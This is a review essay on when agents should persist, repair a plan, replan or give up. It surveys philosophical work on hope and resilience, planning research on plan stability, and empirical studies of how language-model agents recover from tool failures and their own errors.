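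On this account, Gabriel can have the same beliefs as an observer and update them just as quickly. Rioux sees hope as a source of perseverance in addition to epistemic resilience, and thinks it matters most when the evidence against success is too strong for anyone to remain confident. She connects Gabriel's attitude to risk with what he pays attention to, since he thinks more about how good success would be than how unlikely it is. He may need some discipline to do this without forgetting the odds or failing to make other plans.

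Defenders of ordinary expected utility theory will say that Gabriel's values should already reflect how much he wants to be a novelist, so weighting success again overcounts it. Rioux therefore avoids a dispute about evidence but enters one about rational choice. Morton and Paul had already considered Buchak's theory and objected that people who generally avoid risk can still be gritty. Rioux answers that attitudes to risk can differ between areas of life, so someone might be cautious about a sports injury and bold about a career. This requires changing Buchak's original theory, in which each person has a single attitude to risk.

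All these writers concentrate on when to persist. *Giving Up* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that quitting has value too, because people learn about their abilities and which goals suit them by trying, failing and abandoning goals. Someone who persisted after failing would also learn some of this, but a writer who never gives up may not find out whether he would have been a better editor.

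### What experiments show about chosen goals

Psychologists have found that choosing a goal makes people favour it afterwards. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review the evidence in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* and argue that this tendency is often useful outside the laboratory. Researchers measure it by comparing people's choices between the same options before and after they select a goal, or by estimating how much extra value people give to options that fit the goal. Participants often persist when switching would earn them more in the task. The review does not include an estimate of the size of this bias.

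In one experiment, Chu and Schulz had adults and children choose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs before choosing and others afterwards. Those who learned them afterwards tended to stay with their choice. They had not yet invested anything in it, so sunk costs cannot explain this.

In another study, by Holton and other colleagues, participants worked towards a goal step by step while information about the value of that goal and its alternatives kept changing. They sometimes needed to switch goals to do well. As they progressed, they took less notice of the alternatives. More committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the other goals. But people still responded when their own goal lost value, and such a loss was more likely to make them quit than an equal improvement in an alternative.

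Holton and colleagues propose that stable goals save mental effort, protect people from temptation and provide motivation when rewards are distant. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can look only for the ingredients she needs, and is less likely to stop for a takeaway on the way home. If the shop has no pasta sheets, she may drive to another one without reconsidering the meal. A child may also enjoy trying to build a tower to a certain height, even if she knocks it down as soon as it is finished.

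None of these benefits requires her to overestimate her chances. She can save effort and avoid temptation by not looking at alternatives, which is closer to Bratman's stable intentions than to Morton and Paul's resilience. The child's motivation comes from valuing the next block, not from a mistaken belief about the tower. An agent could get all three benefits and still update its probability of success as usual after each failure.

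Morton and Paul's claim concerns evidence that one will fail to reach a goal, which is different from a fall in the goal's value. People's continued response to bad news about a chosen goal therefore doesn't test the claim, though it appears to point away from resilience. To test it, researchers could show the same setbacks to people who have committed to a goal and people who have not, and ask both groups to estimate the chance of success. Higher estimates from the committed group would show that people are resilient in belief. Whether they should be would also depend on how accurate each group's estimates were.

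The experiments raise a problem for anyone who recommends resilience as a way to avoid quitting too soon. If people already persist too long with goals they have chosen, a higher evidential threshold would make them persist even longer. Laboratory tasks are short and have clear rewards, so people may behave differently in a career or a marriage, where Morton and Paul think premature despair is a serious risk.

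## Repair, replan or abandon: what changing a plan costs

An agent that persists with its goal after a failure still has to decide how much of its old plan to keep. On a strict Bayesian view, it should choose the best course from its current state, regardless of the old plan. Bratman thinks an agent should normally keep a plan it has adopted, partly because other people may be counting on it. Researchers in automated planning also disagree about whether a failed plan is still useful.

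### Whether repair saves work

Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that repairing an old plan does not always take less work than making a new one. As Tewari summarises their result, reusing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch, and changing the plan as little as possible can be harder.

Repairing a plan can be as hard as making a new one. If nothing in the old plan is useful, repairing it means planning from scratch, so a method that made every repair easy would make all planning easy. An agent that wants to change as little as possible has more to do, because it must find a plan that works and also rule out every working plan that keeps more of the old one.

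This result concerns the hardest problems, but most failures are easier to repair. A courier that meets a blocked road usually needs only a detour. In a 2005 poster paper for the planning conference ICAPS, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati add that programs for reusing plans don't solve the hardest version of the task, because they return a plan that is very similar to the old one but not necessarily the most similar.

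Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared repair with replanning experimentally. Their repair method, built on an existing planner called LPG, kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could also produce a new plan more efficiently. Plan stability is their term for how little a revised plan differs from the one it replaces. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. If the courier swaps the main road for the lane and keeps the rest of its plan, the distance is 2, because one action was removed and one was added. If it replaces all three actions to go by ferry, the distance is 6.

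Tewari reports some of their figures. In DriverLog-Time, a test domain in which drivers deliver packages by lorry, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0 per cent. As little as 15 to 20 per cent of a plan could survive replanning. Repair's advantage grew with problem size.

Some of those changes may have had no benefit. A courier with five parcels can deliver them in 120 orders, many of them about equally good. If one road closes, a planner that ignores the old plan may return a completely different order even though swapping two deliveries would have been enough. This makes no difference to the courier, but it does to customers waiting at home for their parcels.

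### Who relies on the old plan

Cushing and Kambhampati argue that replanning should not aim for similarity to the old plan. Researchers had justified this aim by reasons such as the cost of rescheduling, the need to keep commitments and users' reluctance to accept a different plan. In their view, all these reasons arise from other agents that are missing from the planner's model.

Their example is a traveller called Romeo, who plans a trip to Los Angeles for a conference and arranges to meet his friend Bob there. The conference hotel then burns down. A planner that changes as little as possible keeps the journey, so Romeo can still meet Bob. But it would also keep the journey if Bob did not exist, and Romeo would then travel to Los Angeles for nothing. Even with Bob there, driving to the city and finding somewhere else to stay may cost more than cancelling the meeting.

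Staying close to the old plan can also break a commitment. In another version, the conference goes ahead, but Romeo has forgotten his trainers and can walk only 500 metres at a time. He has promised to meet Bob at a science museum that is more than 500 metres from any of his other stops. To keep the appointment, he has to change the plan more, perhaps by taking a bus.

They therefore propose planning from scratch, with each commitment added as a goal with a reward. Romeo's planner would keep the meeting with Bob if the reward was worth the trouble and drop it otherwise. The planner should also change its model to account for the failure. If Romeo's car will not start, his starting point and goal have not changed, so a planner with an unchanged model would produce the same plan to drive.

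This is a convincing reply to anyone who values similarity between plans for its own sake. Half-finished work is no objection to it, because a planner starting afresh also takes into account what the agent has already done. The main difficulty is that the agent has to know its commitments. Romeo knows about Bob because they made an arrangement, but a courier company may not know which customers have planned their day around a delivery. In that case, changing the plan as little as possible is a crude way to protect people the planner does not know about.

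### A threshold in the depth of the damage

Tewari's November 2026 paper combines these considerations in one model. Its main variable is the depth of the damage, d, the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to check again. These include every broken action and every action that depends on one, directly or indirectly. The model assigns each response a payoff.

| Response | Payoff |
|---|---|
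| Repair | V − Δ(d) − cᵣ(d) − σDᵣ(d) |
| Replan | V − cₚ − σDₚ |
| Abandon | W |

V is the value of the best plan still available, and W is the value of the outside option. Repairing the old plan costs cᵣ(d) and produces a plan worth Δ(d) less than the best one. Computing a fresh plan costs cₚ. Dᵣ(d) and Dₚ are the distances of the repaired and fresh plans from the old one. The stability price, σ, is the cost to other people of each unit of distance, for example because a supervisor has to approve the change.

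Tewari assumes that deeper damage makes repair more costly, makes its result worse and leaves the repaired plan less like the old one. Replanning costs the same however deep the damage is. The advantage of repair over replanning therefore shrinks as the damage deepens, and it reaches zero at most once. The agent should repair below that depth and replan above it, provided that a fresh plan is worth more than W. If a fresh plan is not worth more than W, the agent should repair when repair is worth more than W and otherwise abandon the goal.

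In Tewari's baseline example, 30 actions remain and V is 40. A fresh plan costs 3 and is at a distance of 24 from the old one. If half the plan is damaged, repairing it costs about 2.6, loses 2.8 in quality and gives a plan at a distance of 3.75. When nobody relies on the old plan, repair is worth 34.6 and replanning 37, so the agent should replan. With a stability price of 0.25, repair is worth 33.6 and replanning 31, so the agent should repair, even though the resulting plan is worse. The next table gives the threshold for several prices, with W at 20.

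| Stability price | Repair if the damaged share is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.67 | Repair is at least as good at any depth |

Now suppose the price is 0.50 and the outside option, W, is worth 30. A fresh plan is worth only 25, so the agent should repair up to a depth of about 0.64 and give up beyond that. This result is strange because the agent gives up to avoid inconveniencing people who rely on the plan, but giving up could inconvenience them more. The model applies no price to the actions that abandonment cancels, unless W already includes it. If the same price applied to cancelling all 30 actions, W would fall from 30 to 15, and replanning would again be better than giving up.

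The stability penalty is also the same for every action, so the model treats Romeo's appointment with Bob the same as a walk that nobody else cares about. Tewari describes the penalty as a simplification. An agent with a record of its commitments could assign a separate penalty to each one, as Cushing and Kambhampati propose.

Sometimes the agent does not know how much of its plan is damaged. Suppose the stability penalty is zero and the damaged share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Without checking, the agent does best to replan, which is worth 37. If it checked first, it would repair at 0.1 and replan at 0.5, for an average of 38.2, so the check is worth up to 1.2. If the damaged share were either 0.5 or 0.9, the agent would replan in both cases and the check would be worth nothing. Always replanning is therefore a sensible rule where failures reliably damage much of the plan and a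 new plan is worth making.

### How far one broken action spreads

The depth of the damage depends on how the plan fits together. If one of n actions breaks, and each is equally likely to be the one, the average number of actions the agent has to check again is:

1 + R/n

R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. In a ten-action plan where each action depends on the one before, nine actions depend on the first, eight on the second, and so on, for a total of 45 pairs. The average is therefore 1 + 45/10, or 5.5. The last column of the table assumes a threshold of 0.32, as in the baseline example when nobody relies on the plan.

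| Ten-action plan | Dependent pairs | Average number of actions to check | Single failures the agent should repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of ten | 45 | 5.5 | 3 in 10 |
| Two chains of five | 20 | 3 | 6 in 10 |
| Ten independent actions | 0 | 1 | 10 in 10 |

In the single chain, the agent should repair only if one of the last three actions breaks. An agent that expects actions to break therefore has a reason to choose a plan whose parts do not depend on each other, even if that plan is slightly worse when nothing breaks.

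The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, because another action may have the same effect as the one that failed. If the courier reaches the bridge by the lane instead of the main road, it can still follow the later steps of the plan, crossing the bridge and going to the house.

### When replanning costs almost nothing

If a new plan takes no computation and nobody relies on the old one, cₚ and σ are both zero. Replanning is then worth V, and repair is worth V − Δ(d) − cᵣ(d), which is lower after any damage, so the agent should make a new plan after every disruption. If others rely on the old plan, the agent should still repair some damage. In the baseline example with σ = 0.25, setting cₚ = 0 lowers the threshold only from 0.65 to 0.48.

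Tewari concludes that as language models make planning easier, the only reason to keep a plan will be that others rely on it. A designer who wants a stable plan will have to penalize the agent for changing it. Otherwise the agent may do what is best by its own measure while its supervisors have to approve one new plan after another.

The conclusion assumes that a new plan is always the best one available. In an appendix, replanning can fail. If it fails one time in ten and leaves the agent with the outside option of 20, free replanning is worth 38 in the baseline example instead of 40. An agent on whom nobody relies should then still repair damage below about 0.24, if the repair is certain to work. Other agents' reliance on a plan is therefore the only reason to keep it when replanning is free and never fails.

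### Repeated repairs

A plan repaired many times may be awkward to work with, like software full of quick fixes. Tewari calls this patch debt and assumes that each repair adds to the plan's running cost until the agent replaces the plan.

Suppose a repair costs 1 and a fresh plan costs 5. Also suppose that each repair adds 1 to the cost of running the plan between one disruption and the next, until the agent makes a fresh plan.

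| Repairs between fresh plans | Average cost per disruption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 |

The agent should repair the plan twice and then replan. At first, a repair saves much more than it adds to the running cost, but the debt builds up until replanning is the better choice. Tewari proves that a run of repairs must end in replanning if the running cost of the debt eventually exceeds the extra cost of replanning. If the debt's running cost levels off below that, or if some repairs tidy up earlier ones, the agent may do best to keep repairing forever.

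When every revision costs something, the agent should put up with a slightly damaged plan that it would not choose if it were starting again. In a version with two periods, where any revision costs κ and a new disruption arrives in the second period with probability p, the agent should carry on if the damage costs no more per period than:

κ / (2 − p)

If a revision costs 6, the agent should tolerate a cost of 3 per period when no further disruption is coming, and 4 when there is an even chance of one. It should tolerate more when disruptions are frequent because a repaired plan would soon be damaged again.

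All these results are theoretical and unreplicated. Tewari tested the model on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no violations. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real agents meet those assumptions. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments the author may hold.

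### Experiments on repair algorithms

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* tests three programs that repair hierarchical plans. Two of them, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, first try to change a small part of the plan. A courier's plan might divide "deliver the parcel" into "cross the river" and "go to the house", and divide the crossing into "take the main road" and "use the bridge". If the road is blocked, IPyHOPPER looks for another way to cross the river. If it finds none, it moves up to a larger task and may eventually have to revise the whole delivery, so repair can gradually turn into replanning.

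The third program, Rewrite, starts from the beginning and looks for a complete plan whose first steps are exactly those the agent has already taken.

The researchers used 20 problems about planetary rovers, 20 about satellites and 30 about filling factory orders. They ran each problem 50 times, with one random disturbance per run and a 300-second limit. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every satellite plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60 and 85 per cent. On the rover problems, SHOPFixer failed 35 times, IPyHOPPER 97 and Rewrite 99. SHOPFixer and Rewrite repaired every factory plan, but IPyHOPPER ran out of time on some, and its success rate on one problem was 72 per cent.

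Rewrite was often the slowest, but the researchers advise against giving this result much weight because they had to implement Rewrite themselves and its inventors had not yet tried to make it efficient. Unlike ordinary replanning, Rewrite also has to reproduce the actions already executed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether repair is faster than replanning.

It does show that an agent may give up because of how it defines a repair. In one case, a satellite had calibrated an instrument and pointed it at a target when the instrument lost its calibration. The planning rules allowed only one calibration before each observation. Rewrite looked for a complete plan with two calibrations in a row, found none and reported that repair was impossible. The other programs treated the preparation as a failed task and calibrated the instrument again.

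Repair time depended on the program as well as the damage. IPyHOPPER was generally faster on the simple satellite problems. SHOPFixer keeps a more detailed record of the dependencies between actions, which saved time on large factory problems. An agent using Tewari's model would need a separate threshold for each program.

### Experiments on travel plans

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repair with replanning. They took travel plans that a customer had already accepted and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. Five hundred cases had one disruption, and 125 of these had no valid plan left because the customer required a particular hotel. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, but a valid plan always remained.

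The first method replanned the whole trip. A language model extracted the customer's requirements, and a constraint solver found an itinerary without considering the old one. The second method, IPyHOPPER, repaired the plan without a language model. In the third, a language model edited the old itinerary by adding, replacing or deleting items. The first and third methods used small versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Recognising that no valid plan exists counts as a success, and the figures for changes cover only successful revisions.

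| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, several disruptions | Changes, one disruption | Changes, several disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini | 97.0% | 93.0% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek | 84.6% | 85.5% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Replanning, Qwen | 91.0% | 84.0% | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| IPyHOPPER repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Editing, Gemini | 87.8% | 67.0% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Editing, DeepSeek | 88.6% | 75.5% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
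| Editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 67.0% | 1.0 | 2.2 |

After a single disruption, IPyHOPPER did as well as the best replanner with far fewer changes. In the 346 cases where both found a valid itinerary, IPyHOPPER made one change and the replanner made an average of 6.8, so most of the replanner's changes were unnecessary.

When there were several disruptions, replanning with Gemini succeeded in 186 cases and repair in 178. Tewari cites this as a sign of the threshold, since replanning did better when the damage was greater, but the difference is small. Both methods succeeded in 167 cases, so replanning alone succeeded in 19 and repair alone in 11. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. With DeepSeek or Qwen, replanning did worse than repair. Tewari explains this by treating an unreliable replanner as one with a higher cost, but placed the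 results on the model's map by judgement and did not fit any of the model's parameters to the data.

Other results fit the model less well. Tewari expected damage to spread through itineraries, because a later flight may make the traveller miss a visit. But IPyHOPPER fixed 95.7 per cent of the repairable single disruptions with one change each, so the damage seldom had to spread. Small changes also sometimes took more computation than replanning. For a single disruption, editing with Gemini used about 23,500 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), compared with about 1,400 for replanning. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds, but when there were several disruptions, it ran out of time in 12 of the 200 cases.

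The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much each change would have to cost for repair to be better than replanning. Suppose a trip is worth V if the revision succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each change costs σ. Ignoring computing costs, replanning with Gemini after several disruptions is worth 0.93(V − 9.1σ), and repair is worth 0.89(V − 2.2σ). Repair is better if σ is more than about 0.6 per cent of V. For a £2,000 trip, that is about £12 per change, which a single cancellation fee could easily exceed.

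Replanning with Gemini and IPyHOPPER identified all 125 impossible requests, while replanning with DeepSeek identified only 85 and editing with Qwen 60. But every impossible request involved a required hotel, so the result is weak evidence of whether these systems would recognise other kinds of dead end.

Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods differed both in how much of the plan they revised and in their limits on time, attempts and the alternatives they could consider. The itineraries with two disruptions were also different from those with three, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of a third disruption.

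### What would test the threshold

A better test would damage the same plan to different depths and run repair and replanning on identical damaged copies. Researchers would record each new plan's value, the computation needed to produce it and its distance from the old plan. The model predicts that repair's advantage over replanning will shrink as the damage deepens and change sign at most once. If repair did worse than replanning after moderate damage but better after severe damage, one of the model's assumptions would be wrong.

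The test should include plans of the same length with different structures. When one action breaks, replanning should be the better choice more often if the plan is a single chain than if it is several short ones, unless the broken action has a good substitute. To test the claim about patch debt, researchers could disrupt the same plan repeatedly and measure whether each repair makes it harder to run or repair again.

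Researchers would also need to separately measure the penalty for changing a plan, for instance from rebooking fees or the time a supervisor takes to approve a change. If they could choose the penalty after seeing what an agent did, they could make the model fit almost any decision to keep a plan. Records from deployed agents would help, but each record contains only the response the agent chose. To estimate what the other response would have achieved, researchers would have to run it too, at least on a sample of the failures.

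## What language-model agents do after repeated failure

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a line of code, and reads the result. If each step works 99 per cent of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it gets through a 100-step task only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If each step works with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is:

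H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Its chance is higher if it notices and corrects some of its errors before they do any harm.

| Share of errors mended | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it has an even chance of completing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 69 |
| Half | 0.61 | 138 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.90 | 693 |
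| 99 in 100 | 0.99 | 6,931 |

Correcting nine out of ten errors helps as much as raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent. This calculation assumes that an error is equally likely at every step, regardless of earlier errors.

### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were told to answer without reasoning first. Five of the seven were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

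Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the drop. The length of the text might have caused it, or earlier mistakes in the text might have led the model to make new ones. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

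Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the invented history had no errors, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but errors made them less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

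A Bayesian agent with the same history of errors would lower its estimate of its own reliability, and might then use a calculator or hand the task back. This loss of confidence would not make its next sum any less accurate. Self-conditioning, however, lowers the model's actual chance of success, whether or not the model has any estimate of that chance. Epistemic resilience would not help, because the model's errors do not come from lost confidence. A self-conditioning model may do better if its earlier mistakes are removed from its context, whereas a Bayesian agent should never want to forget its mistakes, because they are evidence.

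Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. It may also have helped that their history left out their earlier reasoning and that they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models prompted to write out their reasoning were still less accurate after a wrong history.

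Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks soon filled their context window. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made mistakes while checking. Showing a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns worked better, but this method suits tasks where only the latest total matters.

The task is artificial, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 per cent on WebShop's shopping tasks and 48 per cent on ALFWorld's household tasks. These failures included runs in which the agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress. An agent can do either for other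 reasons, so the figures are only a rough guide.

A single wrong value can also persist without causing new kinds of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger of numbered records with thinking turned off. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. The experiment used one small model and does not show that a single reminder would be enough.

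Extra text can also cause errors. When Serval put irrelevant text before each step, the counter went wrong in every run. Even repeating the task's rules before each step led to errors in recognising duplicate records within 25 steps in every run.

### Clearing the history

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing errors from an agent's history prevents further errors, using tasks where a mistake changes something outside the text.

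In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value. They restored each moment, edited the history in one of several ways while leaving the wrong value in the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. The table shows how many of the next two or three entries the agent got right.

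| Change to the history | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| None, apart from filler to match the length | 50% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A truthful note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |
| The error rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

Although the rewritten history contained the correct value, agents given it did worse than agents given the original. An agent that reads an entry as finished has no reason to return to it, which may explain part of the loss, but nearly two-thirds of the loss came from other entries. The truthful note also differed from the rewritten history in its position, its apparent author and whether it indicated that work remained, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of truth. Some agents might also have recovered with more steps, since 71 per cent of the continuations used all of theirs.

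The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. After an agent tried to change some data, the researchers independently varied whether the change took effect and whether the app reported that it had. They ran 1,040 continuations across 65 kinds of task and measured how often the agent completed the whole task.

| | App reports success | App reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change did not happen | 28% | 45% |
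| Change happened | 49% | 38% |

Agents did better with a true report, whether the change had succeeded or failed. In six of the eight models tested, the benefit of a success report clearly depended on whether the change had happened. The two reports also differed in content, because only the failure report included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

These results are compatible with self-conditioning. In the running-total task, nothing outside the text needed fixing, so the model lost little by forgetting old turns. If a mistake has changed a file or a booking, the agent needs to know about the mistake until the damage is fixed. A designer could shorten the history but keep a brief, accurate statement of what is still wrong, much like Serval's reminder.

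### Lessons from earlier attempts

Many agents also store records of previous tasks, including failed ones. They can keep each record in full or use a language model to turn the records into general lessons, such as "check the budget before choosing a product".

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared these approaches on three benchmarks (ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld) with three models (Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B). Each agent went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted new tasks. On average, agents with full records succeeded on 53.5 per cent of the new tasks, agents with stored lessons on 49.0 per cent, and agents with both on 49.3 per cent. A standard agent with no memory of earlier runs averaged about 41 per cent. Memory helped on the whole, but stored lessons did worse than full records in seven of the nine combinations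 of model and benchmark.

A wrong lesson can continue to affect an agent's memory after it is deleted. Suppose a courier agent misreads one failure and stores the lesson that the ferry never runs in the morning. It then avoids the ferry every morning, so its later records contain only trips by road. Even if the lesson is deleted, a model that draws new lessons from those records may again generate the advice to take the road before noon. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". They found associations between old and new lessons that fit this account, but did not show that the old lessons caused the new ones.

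Their remedy is to keep the records, write new advice for each task when it seems useful, and discard the advice afterwards. This raised the average success rate to 59.9 per cent. Discarding the advice did better than storing it in all four combinations tested, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. The researchers were testing their own method and ran each combination three times. The records covered both successes and failures, so the results do not show how much agents learn from failures alone.

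The result is consistent with a Bayesian account. A lesson is a conclusion drawn from evidence, and an agent that stores only the conclusion cannot reweigh the evidence when conditions change.

### How often agents recover

The travel-planning systems in the previous section knew what had gone wrong with their plans, but an agent using real tools often has to find out for itself. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. ToolMaze makes particular tools return either an error message or a plausible but wrong output, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either fault may affect only the first call or be permanent, which gives four types of failure.

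In a quarter of the tasks, a tool that fails permanently has no substitute, and the benchmark counts a correct abort as a recovery. The next table gives the average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

| Fault | Correct response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, first call only | Retry, or use another tool | 81% |
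| Error message, permanent | Use another tool, or abort if there is none | 38% |
| Wrong output, first call only | Notice it, then retry or use another tool | 28% |
| Wrong output, permanent | Notice it, then use another tool or abort | 18% |

The agents were good at retrying after an explicit error and much worse at everything else. An agent has to notice a failure before any view about when to persist can help it. A Bayesian agent would treat a negative stock count as strong evidence of a fault.

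Part of the problem seems to be that agents do not look for faults unless prompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of the tasks when every tool worked. Across the four kinds of fault, it averaged 22 per cent without the warning and 42 per cent with it. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults but only 5 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a trend, especially since they also differ in their training.

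The tools are simulated, and the faults are simpler than many real ones. The recovery rate also combines retrying, switching and aborting, so a high rate would not by itself show that an agent knew when to give up.

Replanning can help even when the new plan looks worse than the original. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave three small models 104 tasks on live websites. An agent that failed a step several times could either continue from its last success or make a new plan, but it could replan only once. Aghzal and colleagues report that replanning substantially improved task success, although the revised plans matched human plans less closely. When GPT-5 nano planned in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact match in its plan fell from 61 to 56 per cent. A human plan written before the failure may no longer be the right standard, because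 the agent has learned something about the website. Language models judged both the plans and the outcomes, which makes the results less certain.

### Why recovery and success go together

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 naturally occurring errors in 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without help, usually within two or three steps, although one recovery took 78 steps.

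On the desktop benchmark, which also includes browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 per cent of its errors. Kimi K2.5 recovered from 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66 per cent. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 33 per cent of its errors.

In successful runs, agents recovered from an average of 71.9 per cent of their errors, compared with 37.8 per cent in unsuccessful runs. This does not show that recovery causes success, because differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the runs are on easy tasks, where agents recover from 80 per cent of their errors and complete 75 per cent of the tasks, and half are on hard tasks, where they recover from 25 per cent and complete 10 per cent. Even if recovery had no effect on completion among tasks of the same difficulty, the average recovery rate would be 74 per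 cent in successful runs and 37 per cent in unsuccessful ones.

The way a run ends can also link the two figures. If an agent runs out of steps just after an error, the error counts as unfixed and the task as failed, both because of the step limit. The reviewers also read whole runs, so they may have been more likely to call an error fixed if the run ended well.

Agents completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks on which they fixed every error, 18.0 per cent of those on which they fixed some and 20.6 per cent of those on which they fixed none. They did no better with partial recovery than with none, but this does not show that recovery is useless, because one remaining error may be enough to ruin a task. To measure the effect of recovery, researchers could save runs at the moment of an error, fix the error in a randomly chosen half and continue all of them. The moments that Pakhomov and colleagues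 saved would suit this test.

Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had fixed one error, it fixed 76 per cent of later errors of the same type and 48 per cent of other errors. This could mean that agents learn from recovering, though an agent that makes the same type of error again has not learned to avoid it. It could also mean that some types of error are easy to fix every time.

A supervisor could use such records to decide when to step in. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would recover. It identified between 59 and 75 per cent of the errors that agents did not recover from, depending on the model. They did not test whether stepping in at those moments improved the results.

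### Repeating a failed call and stopping too soon

An agent can respond badly to failure by repeating an action that will not work or by stopping while the goal is still achievable. There is better evidence that agents repeat failed actions than that they stop too early.

ToolMaze's temporary faults affect only the first call, so a second identical error means the fault is permanent. An agent that knew this would retry at most once. Zhu and colleagues report that agents instead fell into loops of futile trial and error, especially on complicated tasks. This resembles the courier whose fixed policy keeps it pulling a rusted latch, except that a language-model agent usually has its failed attempts in its context.

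Keeping a failed call in an agent's history may encourage the agent to repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues describe an experiment by Gumaan in which small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters became more likely to repeat a failed call once the call and its error were in their history. Changing only the result shown after the call made little difference, so the models may have been copying the call largely regardless of whether it had worked. But agents that tried again with the failed step deleted from their history repeated the call most often and did not complete more tasks. They had no record of the failure, and so no reason to choose a different call.

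Pakhomov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o mini, an older model. It repeated its last request in more than half of its continuations, even when the request had worked and the app had confirmed it.

Newer models may repeat an action for a better reason. When the app wrongly reported that adding a record had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again 51 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after a true report of success. Retrying makes sense when the app reports that nothing has changed, but here it left a duplicate in the database. Repeating a payment could be expensive, so the agent should check the account before retrying if checking takes little effort.

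Evidence that agents quit too soon is less direct. In the runs that supplied Pakhomov and colleagues' saved moments, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases (37 per cent) a wrong value was still in the grid. The agents in these cases had not given up. They apparently took the system's confirmation that it had stored the value to mean that the value was right.

Llama agents with both records and lessons became less successful in later rounds, and some of the less successful agents also had shorter runs. These agents may have been stopping early, but Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

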